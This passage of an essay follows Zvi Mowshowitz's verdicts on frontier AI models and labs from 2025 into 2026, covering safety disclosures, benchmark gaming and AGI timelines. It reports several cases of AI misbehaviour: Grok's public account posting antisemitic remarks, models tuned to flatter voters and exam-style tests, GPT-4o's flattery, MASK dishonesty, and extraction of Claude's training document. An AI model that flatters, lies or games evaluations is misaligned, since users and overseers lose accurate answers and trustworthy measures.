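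However, Anthropic had loosened its own rules on 14 May, eight days before the release. ASL-3 security had required protection against theft of the model's weights by a wide range of attackers, but the new policy no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process those weights. Anyone worried by OpenAI's two days has reason to worry about this too, and it may even look worse, since Anthropic removed a requirement it would soon have to meet.

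*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separately accused the company of dropping an early promise to define ASL-4 before it had an ASL-3 model. An Anthropic employee called this false because the policy included thresholds for ASL-4 and the company had tested Opus 4 against them. Both could be right, because a policy can define when a level begins without specifying its safeguards.

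### xAI and Grok 4

In early July, after xAI upgraded Grok, the model's public account on X (formerly Twitter) praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Mowshowitz wrote in *No, Grok, No* that he had had "very low expectations for xAI", "but not like this". He noted that people had cherry-picked the screenshots and could hide instructions in their messages, and that the private version of Grok reportedly behaved normally. In a statement that Willison reproduced, xAI blamed some bad instructions it had given Grok, including one about not being afraid to offend the politically correct. Mowshowitz had already doubted that a small change to the instructions was enough to cause the behavior, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model.

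xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the worst posts, and published no safety report. It had signed the Seoul commitments, though not the White House ones. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, told critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results, and xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions.

Researchers at rival labs criticized xAI unusually bluntly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of reporting "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #125*, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" and pointed out that every other frontier lab, even Meta, at least published a model card with some evaluations. Both men work for competitors, but anyone could easily check their main complaint. Mowshowitz agreed that xAI had "definitely acted irresponsibly", and added that OpenAI wasn't doing enough either.

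xAI published a risk framework and its first model card later that summer. Its framework allowed it to deploy a model that was dishonest in just under half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and reports that Mowshowitz agrees with its criticism.

Mowshowitz held all these releases to roughly the same rule, that a lab should publish its safety results when it releases a model that might be at the frontier. This rule is stricter than the White House promise, and he criticized OpenAI for breaking it with GPT-4.1 even though he saw little danger. He was less consistent in guessing at motives. He attributed Google's silence to incompetence but treated xAI's as part of a pattern of recklessness. The pattern was real, as Grok 4 had hardly any safeguards,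 while Gemini had, if anything, too many. But Google's failure to disclose was at least as serious, because he ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, and not Grok 4, first in raw intelligence at release.

### Llama 4 and the Arena score

Mowshowitz's distrust of benchmark scores grew over the same months, starting with Meta's release of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April. Maverick had an Arena rating of 1417, which placed it second, but the reaction was the most negative he had seen to any release. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, he reviewed the independent tests and found that Maverick ranked in the middle on some and near the bottom on many. On one test of how well models follow a long story, it did worse than any model before it, although Meta had advertised its long context window.

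The version of Maverick on Arena differed from the one that people could download. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but Arena complained, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to please voters. When Arena added the standard version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which also warned that the differences between many of the scores were marginal. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on a podcast excerpted by Willison that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top of Arena, and that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. That is a decent argument against trusting Arena, but it doesn't explain why Meta advertised the tuned model's score.

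Arena published some of the winning answers, and Mowshowitz found them "absurdly obnoxious and bad". Other readers described them as long, flattering and full of emojis. If voters like such answers, a lab can raise its ranking by making its model worse for users who share his taste.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post said a lab could also gain points by entering several anonymous versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. This works even if the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. With seven equally good versions and a typical random error of 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest rating will be about 13.5 points too high on average.

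Some people accused Meta of deliberately training on test questions. Mowshowitz thought this was probably false, since a model trained on more than 22 trillion tokens will pick up test questions unless the lab works to keep them out. He still moved Meta into the group of labs whose claims he didn't trust. He trusted the claims of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI.

### Grok 4's scores

Three months later he trusted xAI less than Meta. xAI had announced Grok 4 as the world's smartest AI, and its benchmark scores were excellent. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles o3 had done well on, it scored 15.9%, against 8.6% for the next best model. It also came first on several tests run by outsiders. But when Yupp, a competitor to Arena, let people try it on about 6,000 real requests, it came 66th, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed its slowness. Mowshowitz wasn't convinced, because GPT-4.5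 was extremely slow and had Yupp's highest score. He thought Grok 4 was okay, perhaps good, but worse than o3 for most practical purposes. He added it to the models he consulted on important questions, but so far it had been useful to him only for questions about itself.

Mowshowitz's explanation was that xAI had used an enormous amount of reinforcement learning, with high scores as one of its main goals. He didn't consider this exactly cheating, but thought it made Grok 4 do well on anything resembling an exam question and badly on messier requests. That fits both the outside test results and the complaints about the model's writing. He judged the ARC-AGI-2 score to be real, but thought xAI had trained with that kind of puzzle in mind.

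Two of his supporting points are weaker. He contrasted the 44.4% that xAI claimed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, with the 24% that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had measured. But the 44.4% came from Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version that runs several copies of the model at once, and it had tools. Artificial Analysis tested the ordinary model without tools, for which xAI reported 25.4%. The comparable scores therefore differ by between one and two points, which is no evidence of gaming.

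Grok 4 scored 12% to 14% on FrontierMath, behind the 19% of OpenAI's o4-mini. He also took this as a sign that Grok 4 did relatively worse on harder questions. He believed the run included the test's hardest tier, but Epoch AI replied in the comments that it hadn't tried Grok 4 on those questions yet.

OpenAI had a larger gap between its announced score and an outside test. In December it announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, but when Epoch AI tested the released model in April, o3 scored slightly below o3-mini's 11%. The two runs probably differed in computing power and model version, so the gap doesn't prove bad faith either. Mowshowitz still kept OpenAI among the labs he trusted most, which suggests that his ranking depended more on how the models performed in use than on whether outsiders could reproduce the labs' numbers.

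By July he trusted Google, Anthropic and OpenAI most not to target benchmarks, with the reservation about Google and Arena. DeepSeek was the fourth lab he trusted. He thought its scores were accurate but left out a lot, because the lab concentrated on core ability and did less of the other work that makes a model useful. He didn't trust the other Chinese labs or Meta, and he trusted xAI least. He expected models from outside the big three to do better on benchmarks than in use even when labs weren't gaming the tests, because benchmarks miss much of what the big three do well.

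Some Grok 4 users were more impressed than Mowshowitz was. Several programmers preferred it to o3-pro on hard problems. Wildeford tried it, found it about as good as Claude 4 or o3, and concluded that xAI now had a frontier model. Mowshowitz accepted that Grok 4 was in the same range as its rivals in its strongest areas.

xAI had reportedly spent as much computing power on reinforcement learning as on initial training, without getting a dramatic improvement. Some observers took this as a reason to expect slower AI progress. Mowshowitz thought it was only mild evidence for that view and mostly reflected how xAI had done the training. He believed the company had rushed the job and lacked a rich enough set of tasks to train on.

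Janus, a pseudonymous researcher whom Mowshowitz often quotes, argued that none of these scores mattered, because a good model will do good things in reality. Mowshowitz disagreed, for the reasons behind his SAT comparison. He finds benchmarks most useful right after a release, when few people have had time to use the model for real work.

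## August to December 2025: GPT-5, longer timelines and a check on the verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the launch went badly. Users ran into usage caps and missing features, the router meant to pick a suitable version of the model for each request was broken, and many people complained about losing GPT-4o's flattery. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped it, but he thought the models were very good. He judged that GPT-5-Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and GPT-5-Pro, a slower and more expensive version, clearly led their classes, and that the fast version probably did too. He was less excited by GPT-5-Auto, which left the choice of version to the router.

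He explained GPT-5's poor reception by comparing it with that of r1, DeepSeek's open reasoning model from January. Many people had taken r1 as proof that China had caught up. Mowshowitz considered it good but "substantially behind the frontier", and argued that the same factors that had inflated its reputation now hurt GPT-5's. A story about a six-million-dollar model made people underestimate r1's cost, whereas they assumed that OpenAI had spent a fortune on a much larger model, when it had mainly tried to make a good one cheap to run. DeepSeek's clean app, which displayed the model's reasoning, went viral, and so did the complaints about GPT-5. An unfamiliar style made r1 seem better than it was and GPT-5 seem worse, especially to people who never tried the Thinking version. r1 also came out at an ideal moment, while GPT-5 followed o1 and o3, which had already delivered the most impressive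 gains. The parallel did not extend to investors, who panicked over r1 but ignored GPT-5. Mowshowitz took that as a hint that they had got it right the second time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) supports his judgment of GPT-5 more than his judgment of r1. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, r1 scores 139.7, and o1, the best model available when r1 came out, scores 142.7. The best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, so r1 was roughly two and a half months behind, which is too small a gap to call "substantially" behind. GPT-5 scores 150, compared with 147.5 for the previous leader, o3-pro. It also scores almost 24 points more than the original GPT-4, but OpenAI's models had already gained 21 of those points by the time it released o3 in April. How big a step GPT-5 seemed therefore depended on whether people compared it with o3 or GPT-4.

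One reader reread Mowshowitz's GPT-4 review and was still underwhelmed. The reader agreed that models had gone from passing school exams to answering PhD-level questions, but said people still complained that models inserted stray code into large software projects or deleted things at random. The reader thought more intelligence might not fix this without better structure around the model. This objection weakens the inference that better scores lead to more useful work, but it doesn't affect Mowshowitz's ranking of GPT-5.

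### Longer timelines

Mowshowitz worried that officials in Washington would conclude from GPT-5 that AGI was far away, though he had also become less confident that it would arrive soon. He explained why in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution that Labenz introduced "as we head into the final months of 2025". He thought the chance of AGI arriving in 2025 had fallen at least tenfold in four months, to almost zero. The chances for 2026 and 2027 had fallen considerably, and the chance for 2030 only a little.

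Labenz found this puzzling, because GPT-5 was on trend and AI systems had that summer reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students. Mowshowitz replied that the shortest timelines had depended on big surprises, such as a new approach as important as reasoning models, and none had come. He also thought the gold medal sounded more impressive than it was. The IMO sets six problems worth seven points each, and the third and sixth are normally very hard. In 2025 the third was unusually easy. The models solved the first five and got nothing on the sixth, for 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Labenz countered that the contest requires proofs, which are harder to check than numerical answers, so success there suggested that training on easily checked problems would carry over to real reasoning. Mowshowitz had trained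 with future members of the American team as a student, and recalled that he could usually follow their proofs even when he couldn't find them himself. He therefore thought that checking proofs was easier than Labenz supposed, and that the result should change expectations less.

An invented example shows how on-trend progress can lengthen timelines in this lopsided way. Suppose that in April a forecaster sees a 10% chance of a major breakthrough by the end of August, and otherwise expects progress to stay on trend. The April forecast is 0.1 times the first column of chances (with a breakthrough) plus 0.9 times the second (without one). If there is no breakthrough by the end of August, the forecast becomes the second column alone.

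| AGI by the end of | If a breakthrough comes | If progress stays on trend | April forecast | September forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 50% | 4% | 8.6% | 4% |
| 2027 | 60% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| 2030 | 80% | 45% | 48.5% | 45% |

Although the summer turned out the way the forecaster had thought 90% likely, the chance for 2025 falls to an eleventh of what it was, while the chance for 2030 falls by less than a tenth. Almost all of the chance for 2025 depended on the breakthrough, whereas ordinary progress might be enough by 2030.

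So Mowshowitz could lengthen his own timelines and attack people who saw a stall without contradicting himself. On 9 September he attacked them in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. One target was Sriram Krishnan, a White House official who had called imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz accepted this if "imminent" meant within six months, or perhaps a year, and he was willing to treat AGI in 2026 as practically impossible. He would not say the same of 2027, though he would bet heavily against it. If forced to name a typical year, he would pick 2031.

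His other main target was Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, who had written in The New York Times that GPT-5 showed scaling had "lost steam". Mowshowitz objected that GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model. Marcus answered that it was surely larger than GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had stopped scaling, that was even more reason to think scaling was no longer worthwhile. Mowshowitz had already partly agreed that cost made bigger models less attractive, but he thought the labs were now improving models in other ways.

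The two men's timelines were surprisingly close. Marcus thought AGI was 8 to 15 years away, which Mowshowitz called a highly reasonable view. Mowshowitz put Marcus's median at about 2036, five years after his own, and mainly complained that readers of the essay would never guess Marcus expected AGI so soon. He was less fair about Marcus's statement that AGI "by 2027" now seemed remote. He took this to mean before 2027 began, and accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, reported that three leading models all interpreted the phrase as by the end of 2027. On that reading, Marcus's view was much the same as that of Mowshowitz, who would have offered large odds against AGI by then.

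Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, made a deeper objection, agreeing that AI was improving quickly but denying that it was getting closer to AGI. After months of using o3 for mathematics and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, Ruthenis found that the models had less real understanding than expected. On this view, a language model resembles an enormous flowchart. With enough entries it could imitate a general intelligence, perhaps well enough to be dangerous, but the necessary size may be far out of reach. Mowshowitz's trend lines can't refute this, because scores would rise for a while whether Ruthenis was right or wrong. Nesov thought the IMO results made it impossible to rule out AGI from models of roughly the current size. Those models lacked the ability to keep learning, but Nesov thought adding it might not require much more scale.

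Mowshowitz also disagreed with Anthropic, the most optimistic lab. Its Jack Clark still thought that "powerful AI" could be ready by the end of 2026, which would have greatly surprised Mowshowitz. In March, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz bet against it at the time and now put the share at about 40%, with less reaching production. He criticized himself for having hedged too much and said that people should put less weight on Anthropic's projections, mainly those about how fast the technology spreads. A commenter pointed out that Amodei might have meant code at Anthropic, where the forecast could have been more accurate.

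Although Mowshowitz now expected longer timelines, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe had, if anything, gone up, according to Labenz's introduction to the episode. He thought that commercial interests had captured much of the US government's AI policy and that reinforcement learning was making models less aligned.

According to the episode's notes, he also considered working at Anthropic a "net good idea" for someone who wanted to do good, though he thought other organizations might offer more influence. In 2023 he had given only a guarded, conditional yes to a job there testing models for dangerous behaviour. The later answer sounds warmer, but an AI service helped write the notes, and a one-line summary would probably have dropped any conditions he attached.

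### Claude Opus 4.5

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days later. Mowshowitz was more enthusiastic about Opus 4.5 than he had been about any model since GPT-4. In *Claude Opus 4.5 Is the Best Model Available*, he called it the "most intelligent and capable, most aligned and thoughtful model", and recommended it above all for coding, conversation and collaboration. Anthropic had also cut the price by two thirds, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The smaller Sonnet 4.5 was now only modestly cheaper and often needed more tokens for the same job, so there was little reason to use it.

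He did not recommend Opus for everything. He thought Gemini 3 Pro might be better for cold technical answers or just the facts, and either Gemini or OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for generating images. He guessed that those two were also better for routine web searches and simple repetitive tasks. The benchmarks were also divided. Opus led on several coding tests and on an average of 20 scores from the testing firm Vals.ai (63.9% to Gemini's 59.5%). Gemini was well ahead on Humanity's Last Exam without search (37.5% to 30.8%) and far ahead on an extended version of The New York Times's Connections word puzzle (96.8% to 63.8%).

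Some users disagreed with him. One thought GPT-5.1 Pro was still the smartest model overall and that OpenAI's coding model was unmatched for complex backend work. When Mowshowitz polled his followers, they favored Claude for coding but GPT-5.1 for other uses. They were largely Claude fans, so their preference for GPT-5.1 outside coding counts against his broader verdict. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) thought Opus was excellent but found it hard to tell the leading models apart just by coding with them.

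Anthropic admitted that it had failed to remove all the test questions from the training data. Rephrased versions of some questions from AIME, a mathematics contest, remained, and Opus scored 100% on the 2025 contest when it could run code. Mowshowitz presumed that other benchmarks had similar problems, and thought contamination might also explain GPT-5.1's score of 99%.

He was more interested in a document that users had extracted from the model. Opus 4.5 could very consistently recite a long description of how Claude should think and behave, which people called its "soul" document. Janus, a researcher he often quotes, believed that Anthropic had used some form of it in training. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the text was real, but wrote that, taken seriously, it was "a damn great model spec". He particularly liked its instruction that Claude should never assume an unhelpful answer is safe, because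 failing to help has downsides too. Two years earlier he had blamed Claude 2's excessive caution on principles that made refusing the safest choice, so the document addressed one of his oldest complaints about Anthropic's method.

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 also led him to reverse part of that year's move towards longer timelines. The reversal is harder to justify from the index than the original move. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted later, passes within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 and about one point above Gemini 3 Pro. By the argument he had made on the podcast, another on-trend model should not have brought AGI closer. He may have been responding to something the index doesn't measure, such as reports from Anthropic's staff that some of their best engineers now stepped in only when the model needed help.

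### The verdicts against the index

The table compares five of his verdicts with ECI scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The rival is the highest-scoring model that another lab had released by then.

| Verdict | Preferred model | ECI | Best rival | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024: clearly the best | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | GPT-4o | 128.8 |
| March 2025: first for raw intelligence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | o1 | 142.7 |
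| May 2025: probably the best, ignoring price and speed | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025: leads its classes | GPT-5 | 150.0 | Grok 4 | 146.9 |
| Late 2025: best available | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |

Three of the five verdicts match the index. Including his choices of GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in April 2025 would add two more matches. In both mismatches he preferred a Claude model to a rival with a higher score. The May 2025 mismatch is more serious because the 90% intervals for Opus 4 (140.9 to 144.5) and o3 (145.3 to 148.5) don't overlap, while those for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro do.

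Opus 4.5 scores 149.97, practically the same as GPT-5, which Epoch AI sets at 150 to fix the scale. One could not infer his preference for Opus from these scores. They are not very stable, though. Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.5* gives the model 152 and Gemini 3 Pro 153, so Gemini leads by one point instead of three.

Does this mean that he was wrong about Opus? Partly, perhaps. "Most intelligent and capable" is a claim about ability, and the index is real evidence against it. His advice to use Opus every day is a different claim, because it depends on what a person wants done. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI's page gives Opus 77% and Gemini 73%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, Opus gets 86% and Gemini 93%. Someone who cared only about these two tests, and gave coding a share w of the weight, would prefer Opus if

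4w > 7(1 − w),

which means if coding counted for more than about 64%. A programmer and a chemist could look at the same scores and correctly choose different models. The index has to settle on one set of weights for everybody, and no weighting can bring in what the benchmarks never measured, such as price, speed, writing style, or how well a model guesses what its user meant.

Epoch AI found this when it tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the organization expects of employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. But if an index can't show how useful a model is, Mowshowitz's claims about usefulness are also hard to check. His two mismatches could mean that he notices virtues in Claude that the tests miss, or simply that he likes Claude, and we can't tell which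 from the scores.

### The order of the labs in 2026

OpenAI had retaken first place on the index by 11 December 2025 with GPT-5.2, which scores 153.3, and a Pro version at 155.1. Mowshowitz was still using Claude for most things when he wrote *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (16 November 2026). He recommended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest and longest tasks but kept the smaller Claude Opus 5.5 as his default. He also cited the researcher Ethan Mollick's description of Fable as "almost" AGI, though he had earlier thought AGI practically impossible in 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (27 November 2026), he judged that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He wrote that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted, and it seemed to him "pretty misaligned". Astra matched Fable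 on the ECI and scored four times as high on one outside test of alignment. Mowshowitz took the alignment result as a sign that such tests were poor.

In September 2025 he still saw the same three leading labs as in May. By mid-August 2026, Anthropic led Epoch AI's data with 162.5, and OpenAI was second with 161.7. Google's best score was 157.1, from one of its smaller Flash models, only a point ahead of xAI and two ahead of Meta. xAI had fallen further behind the leader, from less than a point when Grok 4 came out in July 2025 to more than six points with Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Meta had narrowed its gap from more than 11 points with Llama 4 Maverick to about seven with Muse Spark 1.2, from a new line of models it began in April 2026. Meta also returned to releasing weights, the practice that had frightened Mowshowitz most in 2023. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open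 and closed*, judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by a wide margin, though still behind the best Chinese ones.
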